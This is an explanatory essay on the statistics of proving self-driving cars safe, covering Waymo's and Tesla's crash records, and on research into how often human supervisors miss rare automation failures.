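By the rule of three, after *n* miles with no events, the event rate is below about 3/*n* per mile with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a record with no events would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

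The rule works for anything that can be counted. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%. If it makes 10,000 payments without an error, its error rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The test cases have to resemble the real ones and be reasonably independent, so repeating one easy task 300 times proves very little.

If something goes wrong during the test, the 3 rises to about 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

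### How many miles it takes to prove a low death rate

Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of this formula to calculate how far a car would have to drive, without killing anyone, to show that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

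Even that is optimistic, because a safe car can easily fail the test. A car twice as safe as a human driver would be involved in an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. A car ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release.

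The fleet of 100 cars now looks dated. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts the arithmetic but questions the small fleet. By its calculation, 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo alone has now driven almost 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But it drove them on public roads, mostly as a commercial service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that evidence on this scale would come after release.

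Driverless Future objects that deaths are the wrong measure to wait for. A car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and minor crashes are common enough to measure. By the blog's figures, a car needs only about 5.4 million miles without an injury crash to show that it matches human drivers on injuries. The blog argues that it is very hard to think of a plausible reason why a car would have far fewer minor crashes than people but significantly more fatal ones.

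This is surely a good practical suggestion, and companies now follow it, but it falls short of proof because the ratio of minor crashes to deaths in the human data reflects how humans crash, and software may crash differently. Koopman and Widen think it is not yet clear how well less severe crashes predict deaths. A faulty update that caused several terrible crashes in a day is a possible example of the pattern the blog describes as implausible. Injury rates are good evidence about deaths, but it is hard to say how good until there are enough deaths to check.

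### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates over 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car). The data run to the end of June 2026 and cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, and the approximate counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected for humans |
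| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, where there are only three crashes, the true average for that distance is unlikely to be above about eight, which is less than a seventh of 58.

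Crash counts can give a very different impression from crash rates per mile. According to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, because it had many more cars on the road. Its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Most of the crashes are minor, and Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, including many scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police.

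The human benchmark takes more work to calculate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. Finally, they raise the injury figure because the US highway safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

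They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's figures count each Waymo in a crash against that car's own miles, so the human figures have to do the same. Dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The adjustment for unreported injuries is probably the easiest to doubt. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Also halving the benchmark to approximate a sober, attentive driver would leave Waymo's rate about 48% lower. Waymo did not adjust for unreported crashes in its comparison of serious injuries.

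The benchmark still can't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It compares Waymo's fairly new cars with vehicles of all ages, so some of the benefit may come from the cars rather than the driving. Robotaxis also travel empty part of the time, when nobody inside can get hurt. Waymo responds to this last point that its airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, are down by the same 82% as its injury crashes. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it makes another driver swerve into a wall, because police records treat human drivers that way. The effect of this omission is harder to estimate.

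Waymo did the analysis and supplied the mileage figures. The crash reports are more independent, because Waymo has to file them with the federal government, which publishes them. Waymo also releases its data so that others can repeat the calculation, and its methods have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, examined the first 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. The L.A. Times notes that skeptics still see an incentive for companies to underreport or misclassify crashes. Waymo would have to be hiding hundreds of injury crashes to erase the difference, which seems very unlikely. But it reported only three serious crashes, so hiding or misclassifying a few more would noticeably change the result. With six, the reduction would be about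 90% instead of 95%.

The newer data allow a partial check for the risk transfer that worries Koopman and Widen. Injury crashes are down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, but there is no separate category for road workers. Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, and make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet whose cars get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers and blame the other driver every time. Waymo isn't in that position, but the 88 crashes could well include some that smoother braking would have prevented.

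All of this applies to surface streets in cities with little snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that they are likely "quite safer" than people in most conditions, but only in the places where they are currently allowed to operate. The record includes no freeway comparison, so it can't be used to resolve the concern about closed work zones that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November. William Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, said that the best automated cars crash less than people, but would not say the same of the industry as a whole.

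### What the record shows about deaths

News reports through October 2026 describe three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025 a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo in stationary traffic in San Francisco, killing one person. In September 2025, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off. In August 2026 a human driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian, throwing their body against a Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reported that the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of these crashes.

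The Dallas crash happened outside the period and area covered by the 271.3 million miles. The other two happened within both, and they are probably two of the three crashes in Waymo's category for serious injury or death.

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over those 271.3 million miles, so two fatal crashes are unremarkable. After two events, the upper limit on the rate is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is about twice the national rate. The comparison is also crude, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

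The Waymo cars caused none of the deaths, but counting zero deaths for Waymo would make the comparison unfair, because the human figure includes deaths in crashes that another driver caused. With zero deaths, the rule of three would put Waymo's rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is almost exactly the human figure, so Waymo would seem to have just about passed Kalra and Paddock's test. A fair test would compare deaths that Waymo caused with deaths that a typical human driver caused, and that human rate is lower than the overall figure. Excluding blameless crashes would also give a car no credit for avoiding other people's mistakes, which is a large part of driving well.

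Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, provide some indirect evidence about deaths. Its software avoided all of the reconstructed crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is limited because Waymo built the simulations itself and past crashes can only test for mistakes that humans made. Together with the fall in serious injuries, these results make it likely that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers on the same streets, but they don't show how many fewer.

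### Tesla's three million miles

Tesla's record is much shorter. Its October 2026 safety report covers 3.11 million driverless miles from January 22 to October 18, excluding miles with a human monitor on board. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

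Tesla's cars had no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles. By the rule of three, this puts their injury crash rate below about 0.96 per million miles with 95% confidence, well under Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. If the numbers are comparable, Tesla's cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

Tesla's count of zero injury crashes includes only those in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash described in Tesla's report in which another vehicle hit an SUV and knocked it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to the hospital. Waymo's method would count such a crash. Including it raises the upper limit to about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, which is still below the human benchmark. The favorable result on injuries therefore holds if few other crashes were excluded.

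Serious injuries are another matter. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have about 0.65 serious-injury crashes in 3.11 million miles. The chance of having none is *e^(−0.65)*, or about 52%. Ordinary human drivers would match a record of zero about half the time, so the record hardly distinguishes Tesla's software from them. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.21, Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury. (It isn't even certain that the count is zero by Waymo's definition, since the SUV occupant's injuries may have been serious.)

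Waymo's benchmark also fits Tesla badly because it reflects the streets where Waymo drives. It is raised by San Francisco, where human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla drove about 68% of its miles in Austin, where Waymo's benchmark is 3.25 injury crashes and 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At the Austin rate, human drivers would have about a 59% chance of no serious-injury crash over the same distance. Another 20% of Tesla's miles were in Dallas, and the rest were in Houston and Florida, for which Waymo gives no benchmark.

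Even in Austin, the two companies may use different streets at different hours. In early September, Tesla's service stopped at 10 p.m., so it didn't run during the late-night hours when human crash rates are high. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that Tesla keeps its paid driverless rides to low-speed streets and parking lots. The median speed before Tesla's 43 reported robotaxi crashes, some with monitors on board, was 1 mph. A benchmark for slow streets in the daytime and evening would probably be lower than Waymo's, which would shrink Tesla's advantage.

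A clean injury record also doesn't show that the cars drive lawfully. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reported that the federal highway safety agency was looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis had exceeded speed limits near schools. Nobody was hurt in those incidents. A car that speeds past schools could go 3 million miles without hitting a child and still be what Koopman and Widen call negligent.

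### Whether old miles count for new software

All these calculations use a single failure rate for the car, even though its makers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from every version it has released. It argues that safety researchers often pool different products this way, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part. Pooling is fine for estimating how many injuries Waymo's service has prevented so far, but much less suitable for judging whether next week's version is safe.

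Driverless Future argues that the changes favor the cars, because a company that finds a fault in one car can fix it in every car, or ground the whole fleet at once, so the failure rate should tend to fall. This is often true, but an update can also introduce a new fault into every car, and repairs don't always work. Koopman and Widen say that how to count miles across upgrades is still an unsolved problem.

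The opposite policy, starting again from zero after every update, would make proof impossible. The figures for December 2025 and June 2026 imply that Waymo's cars drove about 8.7 million miles a month in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. At Waymo's usual rate, that distance would involve about six injury crashes. If a new version doubled the rate to about twelve, the company would probably notice within a month or two. But doubling the rate of serious-injury crashes would add only about one such crash every ten months, and Waymo would almost certainly have another version by then.

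How much old miles count should therefore depend on what changed. If an update only improves how the car handles parking lots, most of its record at intersections is still relevant, as long as the company has checked that nothing else got worse. If the driving model has been rebuilt, the old miles should count for much less. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) described Tesla's planned version 15 as having about ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) as earlier versions. Three million clean miles on those earlier versions would be weak evidence about version 15.

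Waymo says it uses several methods to test every new version against set criteria before release, and makes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can also release a version to a few cars first, as the online shop did with its checkout page, but a fault that kills someone once in 50 million miles would almost certainly go undetected.

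## Estimating how often people notice rare errors

If testing can't establish that a system is safe enough to act alone, its safety depends partly on the miss rate, the share of dangerous failures that the supervisor does not correct in time. Psychologists have mostly measured how often people notice a rare signal. A supervisor who notices a failure may still fail to correct it in time, so the miss rate will usually be higher than the share of failures that go unnoticed.

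A bored supervisor can miss signals for several reasons in one shift. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a watch goes on. The low-prevalence effect comes from the rarity of signals and can appear even at the start of a watch. Automation complacency comes from experience with a reliable machine. The distinction matters in practice because a rest break may restore a tired observer, but failures will be just as rare afterwards, so the low-prevalence effect can remain.

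### Watching for a long time

Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display comes from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published from 1948. His observers watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be attentive had no effect.

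Researchers have argued ever since about why detection declines. In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, observers may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, requiring more evidence before they report a target. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lost sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them.

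That result may be partly an artifact of the calculation, because observers in these tasks raise very few false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce both correct detections and false alarms. If false alarms are already close to zero, only correct detections can fall much, and the calculated sensitivity then drops even if the observers' actual sensitivity has not changed.

People may also stop looking, or start thinking about something else. When researchers reanalyzed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case. Lapses seem the most dangerous possibility for someone supervising a car, since a driver with a strict criterion is at least watching the road.

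One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start a watch expecting more targets than they get. As they learn how rare the targets are, they report fewer of them. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the decline over a watch is a response to rarity, so the vigilance decrement overlaps with the low-prevalence effect.

The decline doesn't appear in every job. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, cites a study of more than a million women screened for breast cancer, in which radiologists' detection rate did not fall with time on task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. This may explain the difference, because a radiologist whose mind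 wanders can look again. Someone supervising a car has to catch its error as it happens, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide to driving than to radiology.

### Looking for something rare

People miss some targets even when targets are common and easy to see. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe) notes that people looking for a perfectly visible T among other letters routinely miss it 5% to 10% of the time. When the letters were clear, these misses were almost random, so someone who missed a T once was no more likely than usual to miss it when the same display came up again.

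People miss targets much more often when the targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for a tool among overlapping, semitransparent objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes two mechanisms that together explain most of the increase.

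One reason people miss rare targets is that they give up searching sooner. If nearly every display is empty, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and a thorough search seems a waste of time. In an experiment by Kunar and colleagues, people took about 2.9 seconds to decide that a display of letters contained no target when half the displays had one, but only 2.3 seconds when 2% did. Eye-tracking studies have found that people searching for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look directly at the target. However, people still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare even if experimenters make them slow down, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

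The other mechanism is a stricter criterion, so someone may look straight at a target, feel slightly suspicious and decide that it is probably nothing. People who have pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times also sometimes press it by mistake, out of habit. When volunteers in the mammogram experiment could correct such slips, their misses at 2% prevalence fell from 18.5% to 10.2%. With the same chance to make corrections, they missed 0.7% when half the images contained a cancer.

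### A worked example with road hazards

Driving gives people much less time to search. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a vehicle braking suddenly. Drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The clips ended by themselves, so quitting a search early can't explain much of the rise in misses. The main cause must be that drivers used a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard when hazards were rare.

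A small model reproduces the result. Suppose each clip gives the viewer a feeling of danger that we can score. Ordinary clips score 0 on average and hazards score 2.4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer reports a hazard whenever the score exceeds a threshold, *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

*misses = Φ(t − 2.4) and false alarms = 1 − Φ(t)*

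The table applies two thresholds to 1,000 clips, of which 40 contain hazards.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarm rate | Errors in 1,000 clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.44 | 17% | 7.5% | 7 misses, 72 false alarms |
| 2.19 | 42% | 1.4% | 17 misses, 14 false alarms |

These percentages are close to the real ones, even though the imaginary viewer is equally good at recognizing danger in both rows. The viewer's sensitivity, which is the distance between the averages, stays at 2.4, and only the threshold moves. Kosovicheva and colleagues likewise found a large shift in the criterion and no significant change in sensitivity.

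The stricter threshold cuts the total number of errors from 79 to 31, so it is a sensible choice if all errors matter equally. They did in the experiment, where the screen displayed "incorrect" after both misses and false alarms. On the road, a miss may be much worse than a false alarm, because it may kill someone rather than cause brief, needless braking. The looser threshold avoids 10 misses but adds 58 false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. A supervisor who drifts toward the stricter threshold will make fewer errors overall but more misses.

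In another experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues found that drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one, and 56.9% when only 1% did. The 56.9% figure is rough, because each of the 32 participants saw only five hazards in the 1% session. Half of the participants had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference.

### How feedback changes the effect

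The size of the effect depends heavily on what people learn about their own performance. Kosovicheva and colleagues ran several versions of the experiment with 16 drivers in each.

| Feedback after each clip | Missed when 50% had hazards | Missed when 4% had hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| On every answer, after a chance to correct it | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
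| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

Without feedback, the difference between common and rare hazards was not significant. Presumably people become more confident in saying "no hazard" when they keep hearing that it was correct, and have less reason to change when they hear nothing.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found a similar pattern. Rarity made people's criteria much stricter but did not reliably change their sensitivity. The shift was larger when people got feedback after every trial, so the researchers warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that less striking results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the likelier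 cause, and they doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding.

Whether a supervisor gets feedback depends on the job. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers provide much of their own feedback by noticing afterwards that they did not need to brake. Someone supervising a self-driving car often gets this kind of feedback, for example when the car seems too close to a cyclist but passes safely. A person who approves an AI agent's payments may not hear about a mistake for months, if ever. The rarity of errors might therefore shift the payment reviewer's criterion less, but a reviewer who never hears about mistakes also has little chance to learn what they look like.

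### Extremely rare targets

Laboratories can't easily test targets that appear in far fewer than 1% of displays, because each participant would have to view thousands of empty ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, instead used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They spotted only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 were this rare.

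Players' detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. This pattern must end somewhere because detection can't fall below zero, so extending the line to failures that happen once in a million miles would be a mistake.

The players often missed particular items but easily found others in the same game, so general boredom is an unlikely explanation. They may have stopped looking for items they hardly ever saw, or may never have learned to recognize them. Either would be a problem for supervisors of automation. A driver who has become good at catching an error the car makes every week, such as braking late, may still miss one it makes once a year.

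The phone game and most of the laboratory studies present separate images, while a supervisor usually watches a continuous scene. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people monitor a moving display of gray disks and confirmed that the prevalence effect occurs there too. However, their rarer targets had a 25% probability, which is higher than the error rate of any system that companies would want to automate.

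### Trusting a machine that usually works

In all of these experiments people did the looking themselves, so none of them tested automation complacency.

The classic demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

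Overall, the system failed about equally often in the two conditions, so rarity can't explain the difference. People who had seen the system get worse seem to have kept checking it, while people who had seen it behave consistently turned to their other work. The effect depended on that other work, since volunteers who had nothing to do except monitor the engine caught nearly all the failures. This is weak reassurance for a company whose supervisors have no other duties, because over months behind the wheel, unlike in a quiet laboratory session, people find other things to do.

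These failures were also more frequent than a good product's would be. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who were also doing other tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable and as they trusted it more. Experiments with a single failure can't cleanly separate the effects of complacency from those of rarity or time on task, but they put people in much the same position as the supervisor of a highly reliable system, who faces all three at once.

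### When the machine gives wrong advice

Some systems help supervisors by marking what deserves attention. Kunar and colleagues tested software prompts of this kind on mammograms, with volunteers they had trained to recognize the cancers. About 2% of the images contained a cancer. Of those images, 60% had a red box marking the cancer, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. The volunteers knew that the boxes could be wrong.

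The table gives the share of cancers that volunteers missed. In one task they looked for a single type of cancer, and in a harder one they looked for several cancerous and benign masses.

| Condition | One type of cancer | Several types of mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate experiment without prompts | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
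| No box | 25.8% | 16.3% |

Correct boxes helped volunteers in both tasks, and misplaced boxes seem to have made them do worse. In the easier task, volunteers did worst when the software drew no box on an image that contained a cancer. They missed about a quarter of these cancers, two and a half times as many as people who worked without the software. They had apparently come to treat the absence of a box as evidence that there was nothing to find. Drivers of a Level 2 car could make the same mistake by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

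Weighting each row by how often it occurred gives an overall miss rate in the easier task of about 11.5% with prompts and 10.2% without them, so software that correctly marked 60% of the cancers produced no overall benefit. In the harder task, the overall miss rate with prompts was about 10%, half the rate without them, and volunteers missed even the cancers with no box slightly less often than in the experiment without the software. But they also wrongly reported a mass in 32% of the healthy images that had no box and 47% of those that had one, compared with 13% without the software. At least some of the improvement probably came from volunteers being more willing to report a mass. Each experiment had a different group of 24 volunteers, so small differences between the experiments mean little.

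Wrong advice can also override what people already know. In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The researchers scored them on how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

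A fall of 100% on this measure would mean that the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other patients, and a larger fall would mean that participants were, on average, more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. Participants adopted the algorithm's mistakes even in some cases that they handled easily on their own. Notes pointing out the relevant data in the patient's chart did not significantly change this.

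The researchers don't think the participants were lazy or consciously left the decision to the AI. If they're right, the participants were still checking the patient's data but drew the wrong conclusion from it, which isn't complacency in the ordinary sense. The figures describe the most misleading predictions, so they don't measure how much harm an average error would do. Nearly all the participants were students, and the researchers also promote the testing method they used. Even so, the result undermines the common argument that human oversight works because a person and a machine with different weaknesses will catch each other's mistakes.

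### How well volunteers predict trained staff

Most of this evidence comes from students and paid volunteers because missed errors are hard to count in real workplaces. A clinic can't count the cancers it has missed until the patients develop symptoms or return for another scan, which may take three years. Researchers can add scans with known cancers to the normal workload, but only a few at a time. One team needed six months to insert 50 at a breast-screening service.

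The trained readers at that service missed 30% of the inserted cancers, a larger share than readers missed when cancers were common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also cites evidence of the effect in airport security officers. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much rarity shifted their criteria. Training may make people better at recognizing a target without stopping them from expecting it to be absent.

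Other studies of medical images have found little or no effect. A 2003 experiment reported that prevalence hardly changed radiologists' performance, but it used a measure that combines results across all possible thresholds. This measure reflects sensitivity and barely changes when people adopt a stricter criterion, so the result is compatible with people missing more targets when they are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with such an effect, because it counted misses directly and found no increase for rare targets, even among novices. Its authors suggest that their task may have been too easy. In the harder mammogram task with prompts, Kunar and colleagues also found no significant effect of rarity, apparently because people missed so many masses even when masses were common.

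The increase in misses therefore seems to carry over to trained staff in many jobs, though not all, and its size is uncertain. The miss rates themselves carry over less well. A driver who sees a situation develop over several seconds has more information than a volunteer who sees a third of a second of it, and a car running a red light is easier to spot than a faint tumor. Drivers are also protecting their own safety. On the other hand, volunteers know that they are taking a test and that a target will appear before long. Their sessions last an hour or two at most, so none of them has spent a year watching a machine do the job correctly.

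Failures of a good driving system are also far rarer than the targets in these studies. Suppose a car averages 30 mph and makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, which would be a terrible record for a driverless car. If each ten seconds of driving counts as one trial, there is one error in about 12,000 trials, a prevalence of roughly 0.008%. The phone-game players found only 27% of the items with a prevalence below 0.15%, and this error is about 18 times rarer than that threshold. An assessor would need evidence from the actual job before assuming that such a supervisor catches 95% of dangerous failures, or even 70%.

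## Judging how well a person supervises a self-driving car

A person supervising a car has to see the hazard, realize the car will not deal with it, decide what to do and do it in time to prevent harm. Drivers have failed at each of these steps.

In February 2024, a Ford running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the Ford's driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. On a Swedish test track, drivers looked straight at an obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it. An operator in an Uber test car took control when an oncoming vehicle entered the lane, but steered into a parked car.

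A person's intervention can itself be the source of danger, as a crash in June 2026 appears to show. A Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that federal investigators concluded he had overridden FSD by pressing hard on the accelerator.

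### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the car asks the person to drive. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, the mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People were slower when holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

An assessor needs to know how long the slowest 5% or 1% of drivers need to take control, because an average is a poor basis for a safety decision. If the average driver takes over in 2.7 seconds and the time to harm is 3 seconds, many drivers will be too late.

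Drivers can also take over quickly but do it badly. In one simulator experiment, the car requested a takeover either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers could take control within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those with five seconds' notice braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers with seven seconds' notice used some of the extra time to decide what to do.

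All these times are measured from a request to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no request, and so also needs time to notice the problem. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the evidence on critical situations comes from automation that prompts the driver. The published times are therefore likely to be too short for Level 2. The averages also leave out drivers who never respond, because they have no takeover time.

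In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers could intervene without waiting for a request to take over. They made their first relevant maneuver later with the automation on than when they drove manually, and they were closer to a collision by then.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), by a team at the carmaker Volvo, provides the best measurement of unprompted takeovers. In two of its three test-track experiments, 76 drivers each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it. The experimenters had told the drivers to supervise constantly and warned them that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane. Drivers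 who looked away too long got a reminder.

After half an hour the leading car suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object about 60 metres ahead, or three seconds away. It was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 18% to 39%. Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, seven never touched the steering wheel, ten never steered, and none braked. A car braking hard from 70 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, so a driver could have watched the object for 1.7 seconds and still stopped before hitting it.

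The drivers seem to have failed at the second of their tasks, realizing that the car would not respond. About 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The typical high-trust driver started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. But the experimenters asked about trust only after the event, and people who have just hit something may explain the crash by saying they trusted the car.

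Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no apparent difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to, and the first group steered no earlier. Drivers hit the garbage bag in 13 of 46 cases and the inflatable car in 8 of 30, almost the same rate, which suggests that the people who hit the bag didn't simply choose to run over it.

This is a problem for companies that rely on cameras to check whether a driver is watching the road. A camera system would have classed nearly all of these drivers as attentive in the seconds before they crashed, because it can measure where they are looking but not whether they understand that the car isn't going to react.

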